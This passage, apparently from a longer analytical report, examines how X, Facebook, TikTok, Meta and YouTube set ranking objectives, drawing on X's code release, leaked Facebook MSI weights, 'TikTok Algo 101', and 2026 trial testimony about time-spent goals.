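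In the worked example, the weights in the second column are public, but an outsider would have to guess every percentage and viewing time, because they come from the live version of Phoenix. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, notes that X published the model's design but not the numbers it learned in training. According to Antipov, X supplied synthetic data for experiments. An outsider can therefore train a model with the same design, but it will have learned from different behaviour and may rank the same posts differently.

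The guide also lists missing pieces of the system that labels posts. X withheld the prompts (written instructions that tell its AI classifiers what to look for) and some of the rule files, and it replaced several cut-offs with the dummy value 9.99. The public code shows that a post with a spam label may disappear from strangers' feeds, but without the prompts and cut-offs, nobody outside X can predict which posts will get the label.

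The risk of abuse is a reasonable reason to keep some of this secret, as it is with Meta's signals for detecting harmful posts. It is a weaker reason to keep the ranking weights secret, which X withheld in January for security reasons and published seven months later.

Several commenters on Slashdot objected in August that nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs the code it publishes. One expected the general code to be genuine but doubted that it would include the "levers" that staff can pull on the live system. Others thought the release was still worth having because it gives people some insight into how such systems work.

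Some evidence suggests that much of the code is real. It includes details that would be strange to invent, such as unfinished features, a rule for Brazil's 2026 elections and penalties that change by round percentages every few weeks. Publishing a false version and updating it often enough to keep it plausible would take a lot of work, and any employee could expose it. But X could still mislead people by leaving out one file that raises the scores of a few accounts, even if everything else were authentic.

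Responding to critics, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems, including the ranker, and that X's engineers would consider improvements the public submits. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that Coleman wanted people to audit and criticise the code, and that unnamed academics had seen it before its release. Running the ranker is a good way to test how the published code behaves, but neither that nor the academics' early access can establish that the app uses the same code and settings to choose posts.

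X also began testing a tool that lets people download a summary of the labels its live system has applied to their account and posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their…*). The tool is meant to help them find out about shadowbans, restrictions on a post's reach that X imposes without telling the author. An author who finds a spam label can look up the published rule for posts with that label. The summary gives only totals for one calendar month, so it won't explain why a particular post did badly. It also doesn't show how X ranked other people's posts for the user.

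On July 15, 2026, Musk said that X would publish its entire codebase after completing a security review, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). He also said X would invite third parties to verify that the live system matched the published code. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. In January, for example, X promised updates every four weeks, but the next major update came in May.

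A convincing check would require access to X's servers, where reviewers could compare the running software, its settings and the trained model with the public versions. They would also have to repeat it, because a check in August would not have covered the weights in use by December. Meanwhile, researchers can study the feed itself, as a Stanford-led team did in work described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), and the European Commission can demand internal documents in its proceedings against X.

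Even if the published code exactly matched the system X runs, it would not show why X chose the weights. X could settle the question of "unregretted user-seconds" fairly easily by publishing the survey question it uses to measure regret, if it has one, and the test results that led it to raise the penalty for "not interested" four times in four months. Musk's promise to publish the code does not cover those results, because they are not part of any codebase.

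## What did leaked documents show about Facebook's and TikTok's objectives?

Platforms rarely publish their launch metrics or explain how they chose their weights. Leaks in 2021 gave outsiders some of this information about Facebook and TikTok, but both companies have changed their systems since.

The Facebook documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who disclosed them to US regulators and Congress. Many concern "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a measure that Facebook made central to its News Feed in 2018. The TikTok leak was a single document called "TikTok Algo 101", which an employee gave to The New York Times.

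### Why Facebook adopted a new metric

Facebook wrote in *Hard Questions* (2017), a post about social media and well-being, that it wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions with friends and family. A month later, the head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. It would also prioritise posts from friends and family over public content. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he expected the changes to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable.

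Internal documents gave another reason. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff never fully worked out why, but they thought the amount of professional video in the feed was probably part of the problem. They feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

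In a training video, an employee gave both reasons for the change, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn people into zombies with too much video and that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The reasons are compatible, and Zuckerberg had said publicly that the change would be good for the business in the long term. But the decline in engagement got much less publicity than the research on well-being.

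### How Facebook gave "meaningful" a number

The News Feed team had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Metz describes two main sources of evidence in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to estimate how many extra posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write.

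These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 5, 15 or 30 (news reports differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

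Facebook used the points both to measure the success of News Feed, by adding up the interactions that took place, and to rank posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs the ranking formula as a weighted sum, in which Facebook multiplied the probability of each interaction by its points and adjusted the result for how close the viewer was to the person posting. The formula was therefore nearly the same as the team's goal, which is unusual.

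Here are two invented posts, both shared by a friend of the viewer, whose interactions count in full:

| Predicted interaction | Points | Friend's new puppy | Article attacking a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% (love) → 0.20 | 4% (angry) → 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% → 0.30 | 3% → 0.90 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% → 0.01 | 2% → 0.10 |
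| **Score** | | **0.71** | **1.25** |

The article ranks above the puppy post because people are more likely to argue about it. If a stranger had posted the article, the 0.3 multiplier would have cut its score to about 0.38, and the puppy post would have ranked higher. The multipliers therefore favour posts from friends, as Facebook promised, but they give little protection against a divisive article that a friend has reshared.

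Facebook's surveys did not ask whether people were glad to have seen a post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society made a similar criticism, telling CNN that the leaked document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A long comment earned 30 points largely because of what it meant to the people interacting and because it might encourage more posting. Facebook could truthfully say that it had consulted users, but the score did not measure how much people reading the feed said they valued what they saw.

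The points also only loosely matched one of the survey's main findings, that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. A significant comment received 30 times as many points as a like, while a friend's interaction received only about three times as many as a stranger's, assuming that friends counted in full. The gap between comments and likes may partly reflect how rare long comments are.

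### What researchers found about outrage

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was spreading best. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. An internal Facebook memo that November found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation does not show that Facebook's ranking caused the pattern, because a provocative article may attract both clicks and angry comments however Facebook ranks it.

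Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts are more believable because they were unflattering to admit and several parties in different countries described the same incentive, though parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own behaviour, and nobody seems to have checked the Polish estimate against the posts.

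Experiments gave stronger evidence. Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked posts higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share them. When Facebook reduced its effect on political and health posts, false content spread less, and the company made that change permanent in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but told her, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A fix for the feed now had to avoid materially reducing MSI, which had begun as a way to measure whether the feed was good for people.

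Facebook's spokesman responded that political divisions in the US had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is a fair response to the claim that the ranking change caused polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the formula rewarded divisive posts.

### The angry reaction

The best-known number in the documents is the weight of the "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, traced how it changed:

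| Date | Angry | Other reaction emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rose to 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline implied Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus, when "love" got the same five points. Facebook's engineers reasoned that choosing any emoji takes slightly more effort than clicking "like" and shows a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook tended to give new features very high weights to get people to use them, so a large weight did not necessarily reflect what people valued. For example, the weight on live video could reach 600 times that of a like.

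By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight that the ranking system gave these reactions, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute, apparently because they did not want to treat emotions differently. When the company did cut the weight in 2020, staff consulted its communications department on whether setting it to zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

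After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, people saw less misinformation and less violent content, and, according to one document, their activity on Facebook did not change. This may be partly because angry reactions were rare compared with likes. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have contributed only about 3% as many points as the likes, but they mattered because they were concentrated on certain posts.

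In the puppy example, setting the angry weight to zero lowers the article's score from 1.25 to 1.05, so it still ranks first. The 30 points for comments affect the score far more than the angry weight does.

Meta now counts a predicted angry reaction against a post and relies less heavily on conversation. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Its current list of predictions includes several kinds of viewing time.

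### Facebook's reply, and what happened to time spent

After Haugen testified to Congress in October 2021, Zuckerberg told staff that Facebook did not put profit first, and cited the MSI change as evidence (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He said the company had made the change "knowing it would mean people spent less time on Facebook", because research suggested it was better for their well-being. He also argued that advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content.

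The documents partly support Zuckerberg. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted. But Metz quotes a 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that MSI improved during 2018. Both could be right if people spent longer in the feed but less time elsewhere on Facebook, or if the two documents used different comparisons.

In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) announced that it had reduced time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, partly by showing fewer viral videos. The BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* notes that this drop of about 5% came before the January 2018 News Feed change, so it cannot measure the effect of MSI.

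Even so, Facebook knowingly made changes that reduced time spent, which is good evidence that it was not simply maximising minutes. This does not show that it put well-being ahead of the business. In the August 2018 tests, time spent fell, but MSI slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. A company that cares most about keeping its users would accept less time spent in return for those gains.

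In April 2018 Facebook staff found that optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing daily use among Android users in India. According to a 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and showing more recommended video. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and "appropriate amounts of video". Facebook had justified MSI partly by citing research that watching a lot of video was bad for people, yet it brought some of the video back where MSI reduced usage. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

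### The "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook asked people whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report, describe what happened next:

1. The answers showed that posts with a large audience were more likely to get a "bad for the world" rating.
2. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts people would rate that way, and the feed demoted those posts.
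3. People saw less objectionable content, but they opened Facebook less often.
4. The team tried again with a larger set of posts and a weaker demotion. More of the objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell.
5. Facebook approved the second version.

The team evidently thought the first version had done what they wanted. Their summary was that "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

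Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first version cut views of these posts by 20% and sessions by 0.1%, while the second cut views by 8% and left sessions unchanged. For someone who opens Facebook ten times a day, a 0.1% drop means fewer than four missed visits a year. A company that wanted above all to reduce views of posts its users called bad for the world would probably have chosen the first version. Under a rule that sessions must not fall, it would have to choose the second, even if the first had cut views by 60%.

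This is how a launch metric can become the effective objective. The formula included a prediction based on what users said, and Facebook could accurately have said that it was demoting posts people considered bad for the world. But the effect on sessions limited how strong the demotion could be. Sessions were a guardrail in this case, because the team aimed to reduce bad content and the released version still did so. But a guardrail that allows no loss takes priority over everything the team is trying to improve.

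Facebook's spokesman replied that no News Feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". The New York Times had reported mainly on sessions and had not claimed that any measure was the only consideration, so its account is compatible with his statement. Caution about losing sessions can also be defended, because people who come back less often may be getting less out of Facebook, and a survey about what is good for the world doesn't measure whether they enjoy it.

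The test is more informative alongside Facebook's other decisions:

| Change | Reported cost | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer viral videos, late 2017 | Time spent | Made the change |
| MSI, 2018 | Time spent, in one set of documents | Made the change |
| MSI in India, 2018 | Daily Android users | Moved towards a mixture of MSI and video |
| Less downstream MSI for other topics, 2020 | Possible loss of MSI | Would not launch if the loss was material |
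| Strong "bad for the world" demotion, 2020 | Sessions | Released a weaker version |

Facebook accepted people spending less time on it but resisted losing visits, users and interactions. This pattern fits Cunningham's view that company leaders care most about long-run retention, but five decisions are too few to establish a general rule. Facebook also sometimes put quality first temporarily. After the 2020 US election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but an executive said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

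### "TikTok Algo 101"

TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote their document to explain the recommendation system to colleagues without technical training. According to Gizmodo, the employee who leaked it was disturbed by TikTok's tendency to push people towards "sad" content. The New York Times reported on it in December 2021 and quoted this formula:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

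Milli and colleagues interpret it as an ordinary weighted sum, in which *P* is a probability, *E* is an expected amount and *V* is a weight:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plike × Vlike | Chance that the user will like the video, times the weight of a like |
| Pcomment × Vcomment | Chance that the user will comment, times the weight of a comment |
| Eplaytime × Vplaytime | How long the user will probably watch, times the weight of viewing time |
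| Pplay × Vplay | Chance that the user will play the video at all, times the weight of a play |

The document described the equation as "highly simplified" and said the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* reports that the system also estimated how interesting a viewer would find each creator.

Two of the four terms concern viewing, but the Times did not report the weights, so readers could not tell whether viewing time dominated the score. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes an email from Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document, calling the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed TikTok's success to its huge amount of data and very engaged users.

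TikTok's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes a flowchart in which daily use depends mainly on time spent and retention, which in turn depend largely on interactions and video quality. The Times concluded that TikTok had chosen to optimise for both retention and time spent.

The formula has no term for retention, so TikTok would have had to pursue it through its choice of weights. The document, as reported, doesn't show how TikTok chose those weights, or what the company would do if a change made people watch for longer but return less often.

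A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that the leaked document was authentic and said it was for less technical employees. In a public explanation from that period, quoted by Milli and colleagues, TikTok said it weighted behaviours "based on their value to a user". According to We Got This Covered, the internal document listed four kinds of value: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. TikTok's public wording covers at most the first two of these.

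A user could not have learned from the phrase that TikTok's goals included time spent, though TikTok might have defended it as Meta defends its relevance score, by treating use as a sign of value. The four-term formula is out of date, since by 2024 TikTok's engineers had described a version that also included predicted survey answers.

### What can a leak establish?

One authentic document can be enough to show that a public statement was misleading. In 2017, Facebook told the website Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", when it actually weighted them five times as much.

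It is much harder to establish from a leak how a company usually behaves. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied for Facebook that the newspaper had cherry-picked quotations, and that a company may reject a researcher's idea because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021) reports that Zuckerberg likewise complained of a "coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents". They had a point, because an employee alarmed by a product will probably copy the most alarming documents. Facebook may have released other changes that reduced sessions, and the leak might not include them. But the company had the full record and could have published such examples itself.

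Outsiders can now check some of the journalists' choices against a public archive of material from the Haugen leak. According to The Journalist's Resource, the archive opened in October 2023 and has more than 800 documents and about 20,000 images. It does not include what the leak left out, but courts can fill some of those gaps by ordering companies to hand over documents, as in the 2026 trials of Meta and YouTube.

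Readers can also mistake a draft or an opinion for policy. In 2019, for example, a proposal circulated at Facebook to cut the value of several reactions, including "angry", to that of a like or to nothing. Someone who found only that proposal might think Facebook made the cut that year, but every reaction still counted for four likes. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 files in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a mix of launch announcements, proposals and personal essays. In one presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranked feeds increase use but make people's friendships on Facebook less meaningful. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, so it would be wrong to cite it as something "Facebook knew".

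The leaked weights come from different dates. Facebook gave a significant comment 30 points in early 2018, later cut the angry reaction to zero, and in January 2021 capped live video at 60 times the value of a like. A list that combines all of Facebook's leaked weights could therefore describe a formula that it never used. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a 2021 summary of the weights, warns that they come from past documents and may not match the current system. Meta may have changed them again in the five years since.

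## Did Meta and YouTube stop setting goals for time spent?

Courts can order companies to hand over documents that no employee has leaked, and lawyers can question executives about them under oath. In 2026 Meta faced trials in Los Angeles, New Mexico and Oakland over harm to young people, and lawyers raised its goals for time spent in all three.

Meta set goals for time spent in the mid-2010s, as Mark Zuckerberg has admitted. By 2021 it seems to have replaced them with goals for visits and active users. But it kept forecasting time spent and comparing it with TikTok's, and it has used time in the feed to approve at least one ranking change. YouTube also had a goal for viewing time, which it aimed to reach by the end of 2016. Outsiders know much less about what replaced that goal.

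### What Zuckerberg told Congress

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, K.G.M., is a 20-year-old woman who says she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She accused Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, of harming her mental health by designing their apps to be addictive. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge how thousands of similar lawsuits might end.

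Zuckerberg testified on February 18, 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded him that he had told Congress he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". A Reuters story in Cyprus Mail says he made the statement at a 2024 hearing and paraphrases it as a denial that teams had the goal of *maximising* time spent.

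The difference between these two versions matters because a manager who tells a team to raise time spent by 5% has set a goal of increasing it, but not of maximising it. The wording that the Daily Journal quotes rules out both goals, so it is harder to defend.

Zuckerberg told the jury that Meta once had goals for time spent. He said that "at some point" he decided he did not want teams to have them, and that the company focused on "utility and value" instead. He strongly disagreed that his testimony to Congress had been inaccurate.

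If he is right, he was telling Congress how Meta worked by 2024, so an email from 2015 cannot show that he misled it. The date of the change is therefore crucial, but the phrase "at some point" leaves it unspecified.

### What the documents contain

Lawyers in the Los Angeles and Oakland cases produced evidence from several periods:

| Date | Author or document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | Emails from Zuckerberg | Aims to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, including 12% for 2016 |
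| About 2015 | Internal document | A goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram |
| 2016 | Internal email | "Teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal |
| January 2021 | Email from Max Eulenstein, a vice president of product | Product teams were trying to maximise how often people opened Instagram |
| 2022 | "Milestones" for Instagram | Average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026 |
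| No date reported | Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram | A personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent |

The first three rows leave little doubt that Meta set goals for time spent. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) gives the 12% figure. WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* describes the goal for 10-year-olds, who were too young to be allowed on Instagram. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email from more than ten years earlier. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes the 2016 email, which was an exhibit in Oakland.

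Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also conceded, in a deposition for the New Mexico case, that he had initially set employees goals to increase the time teenagers spent on the platform.

These documents mattered to K.G.M.'s case even if Meta later changed its goals. She was about ten in 2015 and 2016, so the goals applied while she was a young user. Lanier made this point to Zuckerberg, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. The documents are much weaker evidence of what Instagram's feed optimises now.

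A Meta spokesperson objected that many of the newly released documents were nearly ten years old. That objection is fair for the first three rows of the table but not the last three. Mosseri's remark must date from 2020 or later, because he credited Reels, which Instagram launched that year, with having "driven time to all-time highs".

Jurors also saw a message in which a Meta insider called the algorithm "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". This message is weaker evidence than the emails about targets, because the insider may have meant that Meta chose the weights by testing their effect on engagement, or may have been expressing frustration with the product. Zuckerberg disagreed that the algorithm was designed simply to maximise engagement.

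### Is a milestone a goal?

The 2022 document is the most difficult for Meta because its milestones, which may have been targets, ran until 2026. In *Takeaways*, a CNN report on the testimony, Duffy, Delouya and Miracle quote Zuckerberg's explanation of the milestones: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." Quartz called the argument over whether they were milestones or goals "semantic trench warfare".

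However, companies do forecast many things without setting goals to increase them. To buy servers and predict its advertising revenue, Meta needs to estimate how much people will use Instagram. The increase from 40 minutes to 46 is just under 5% a year, well below the 12% that Zuckerberg wanted for 2016, and an analyst could have projected it by extending a recent trend.

What matters is how managers react when the number falls short. Suppose Plaza, the invented app from earlier sections, expects daily use to reach 42 minutes this year and it stays at 40:

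| If the 42 minutes was… | What Plaza's managers do next |
|---|---|
| A forecast | The finance team lowers its revenue estimate |
| A team goal | The head of the feed team has to explain the shortfall and find changes that add minutes |
| A basis for launch decisions | Managers start to favour ranking changes that add minutes, even if no team has a target |

The same slide could have led to any of these reactions, so the word at the top of it is poor evidence of which one occurred. Finding out would require Instagram's performance reviews and launch decisions from 2023 onwards.

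Zuckerberg's own explanation implies that the milestones were a standard for judging work as well as a forecast. If good work should lead to 46 minutes, then 40 minutes suggests that the work was not good enough. A product manager who heard that from the chief executive would have a reason to care about minutes even without a formal goal.

Mosseri's "stretch goal" is harder to explain as a forecast, since he used the word "goal" himself and named a competitor to beat. Zuckerberg replied that Meta tries to make its services more valuable but also measures its progress against competitors such as TikTok, and that time spent was a proxy for this. A personal ambition also differs from a target Meta uses to judge a team. Still, Mosseri runs Instagram, and his staff would probably consider his ambitions when deciding what to build. Of all the exhibits, this one is the hardest to reconcile with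 a claim that Instagram had stopped trying to increase time spent.

### From minutes to visits

Some of the best support for Zuckerberg comes from Tristan Harris, a former Google designer and critic of Meta who campaigns against manipulative technology. Harris testified to the Senate in April 2021. According to a senator's follow-up question, printed with Facebook's (2021) written answers, he said that Facebook did not measure its teams' performance by time spent, but did rely on the number of sessions and on growth in the number of people active within seven days. He added that the company had briefly tried setting teams goals for social impact, then abandoned them.

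The senator asked Facebook to list the metrics it used to set goals for its product teams, particularly the News Feed team. Facebook began its answer by saying its goals and incentives were aimed at "building the best app over the long term". This opening does not show whether the teams had targets for minutes, visits or survey scores.

Eulenstein's email, from three months before the hearing, supports Harris's account. TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* quotes Eulenstein as writing that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as many times as possible that day, "But that’s exactly what our product teams are trying to do." Harris, an outside critic, was describing Facebook, and Eulenstein, a senior manager, was describing Instagram, so the change had probably reached both apps by then.

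Setting a goal for visits instead of minutes can change which version of a feed Meta releases. Suppose a ranking change raises visits by 1% but shortens each visit by 2%, perhaps because people find what they want sooner. Total time would fall by about 1%, so a team with a goal for minutes would drop the change, while a team with a goal for visits would want to release it.

More often, the same changes serve both goals. If people open Instagram ten times a day for four minutes each time, they spend 40 minutes on it; at 11.5 visits of the same length, they spend 46. Teams that pursued only visits could therefore have met the 2022 milestones exactly. In that case, Zuckerberg's statement about team goals would be true, and K.G.M.'s lawyers would also be right that Meta planned for people to spend more time on the app.

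Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves suggests that visits are a better measure than time spent, provided that people decide deliberately when to open an app. But Eulenstein complained that maximising visits did not match what anybody wanted. A team can increase visits by sending more notifications or strengthening a habit, without making the app more useful.

Not everyone who worked at Meta accepts that the company had dropped time spent from its goals. Kelly Stonelake, who left after nearly 15 years, told Bansal for *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (2026) that people inside the company often framed its growth goals in terms of "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent". She did not say which years she meant, and she is suing Meta over alleged discrimination and retaliation, so she is not a neutral witness. Her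 mention of opens per day does match Eulenstein's description.

"We do not goal on teen time spent today," a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, according to TechDaily. If this is accurate, no team at Meta has a target for teenagers' minutes. The denial does not cover targets for adults' minutes or teenagers' visits, or how Meta decides which ranking changes to release.

### Does time still decide which changes Meta releases?

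In the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case over Instagram and WhatsApp, Zuckerberg said that Meta does not "optimize directly" for time spent. TechYes' *Meta doesn’t ‘optimize directly’ for time spent on its platform* reports his explanation that he did not want a team to release a version of the algorithm just because people spent 20 seconds longer in the app.

This claim goes further than his statement to Congress, because a company that sets its teams no goals for time spent could still release every change that increases it. The claim is also easier to check, because Chen and colleagues studied Meta's reasons for approving changes to Instagram's ranking formula.

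These records broadly support Zuckerberg. Instagram used several measures, mostly sessions, and accepted a loss of time spent when it had other goals. One term passed because it raised time in the feed, but Zuckerberg described a preference, not a rule that Meta enforces. The word "directly" also allows for many indirect uses of time spent. Instagram's formula includes a prediction of viewing time, and Meta considers gains in time spent when it judges whether a model justifies the computing power it uses.

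### The argument that value leads to use

When Lanier pressed him on time spent, Zuckerberg said his "basic assumption" was that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. He distinguished this from giving a team a goal of encouraging people to spend more time.

Lanier asked whether people also do things more when they are addicted to them. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that", according to *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). He added that it could be true but that he didn't think it applied to this case.

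Lanier had found the weak point in Zuckerberg's reasoning, which is that habit and poor self-control also increase use. Even if valuable apps always get more use, as Zuckerberg assumed, this only lets Meta predict that a better Instagram will get more use. To treat time as a "proxy" for value, Meta has to infer value from use, and for that it needs evidence that habit and compulsion are not responsible. Survey answers about regret, or data on how many people leave when the app suggests a break, would help.

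Questioned by his own lawyer, Zuckerberg also defended Meta's motives. He said people mischaracterise the business when they claim that it earns more by pushing people to maximise their time. He said he did not care about the next quarter and wanted people to have a good experience so that the platform would last. Teenagers, he said, bring in less than 1% of advertising revenue. Mosseri had testified the week before that decisions that are profitable but bad for people's well-being are "not good for the company, over the long run".

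That is a reasonable argument against the idea that Meta wants as many minutes as possible from teenagers in the short term, but it does not remove the motive to form lasting habits. An internal document from 2020 indicated that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Another, Duffy and colleagues report, advised attracting children before their teens in order to succeed with teenagers. A company that plans for decades may care far more about whether a teenager is still a user at 30 than about that teenager's advertising value now.

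### YouTube's billion hours

No one disputes that YouTube aimed for people to watch a billion hours of video a day by the end of 2016. The company organised several years of work around this goal.

The goal was for total viewing time, which YouTube could increase by attracting more people or by getting each person to watch for longer. Two billion people watching for half an hour would have met it, as would one billion watching for an hour. For a team working on recommendations, though, the second way is more obvious. YouTube had added watch time to its recommendation signals in 2012, so for several years the ranking system and the company's main goal both rewarded longer viewing.

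Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, told the Los Angeles jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time". He used the present tense, and the deadline for the billion-hour goal had passed more than nine years earlier, so that goal does not prove him wrong. His testimony also fits YouTube's earlier statement that its recommendations have focused on satisfaction since 2016.

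The word "maximize" makes the denial easier to defend, because the denial is true if YouTube gives up even one minute of watch time for some other benefit. YouTube has given up more than that. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, for example, watch time fell for weeks before it recovered. A company that released only changes that immediately increased watch time would have dropped this one.

But a system can heavily favour time spent without maximising it. For example, YouTube's "valued watchtime" gives a long video more credit than a short one that people like equally. YouTube has not disclosed what targets its recommendation team has had since 2016 or which measures it uses to decide launches, so Goodrow's statement is plausible but nobody outside the company can check it. Meta's record looks worse partly because more of its documents are public.

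### What the juries decided

Fortune (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm their platforms caused and awarded K.G.M. $6 million in total. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

The verdict did not settle whether either company still had goals for time spent. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal during the trial that there was ample evidence that Meta had sought engagement and that this was not in dispute. In his view, the plaintiff also had to show that Meta had intentionally addicted its users in a way that the law recognises, and that this had harmed her.

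A juror could have believed everything Zuckerberg said about dropping the goals and still found against Meta, because K.G.M. began using Instagram years before 2021 and because infinite scrolling or notifications can cause harm whatever the teams' targets are. A juror who thought Zuckerberg had misled Congress could still have found for Meta if convinced that K.G.M.'s difficult childhood explained her illness. The jury could also have held Google liable without rejecting Goodrow's claim about what YouTube is designed to do.

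A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users, and the company faced a penalty of $375 million. Because the verdict concerned the truth of Meta's public statements, it bears more directly on whether people should trust the company's descriptions of its apps. It was not a finding about ranking, though, and a company can mislead people about an app's risks while accurately describing its feed's objective, or the reverse.

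### The settlement with the states

The Oakland trial might have tested the 2016 email about "teen time spent" more thoroughly, but it ended early. It began on August 18, 2026, with four states seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties and changes to Meta's apps. On August 26, Meta and 51 attorneys general from states and territories announced a settlement. PPC Land reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment that day, making the terms both sides had agreed to a court order.

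The states had accused Meta of deceiving the public about the risks of its apps, of using features that induce compulsive use, and of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on these accusations.

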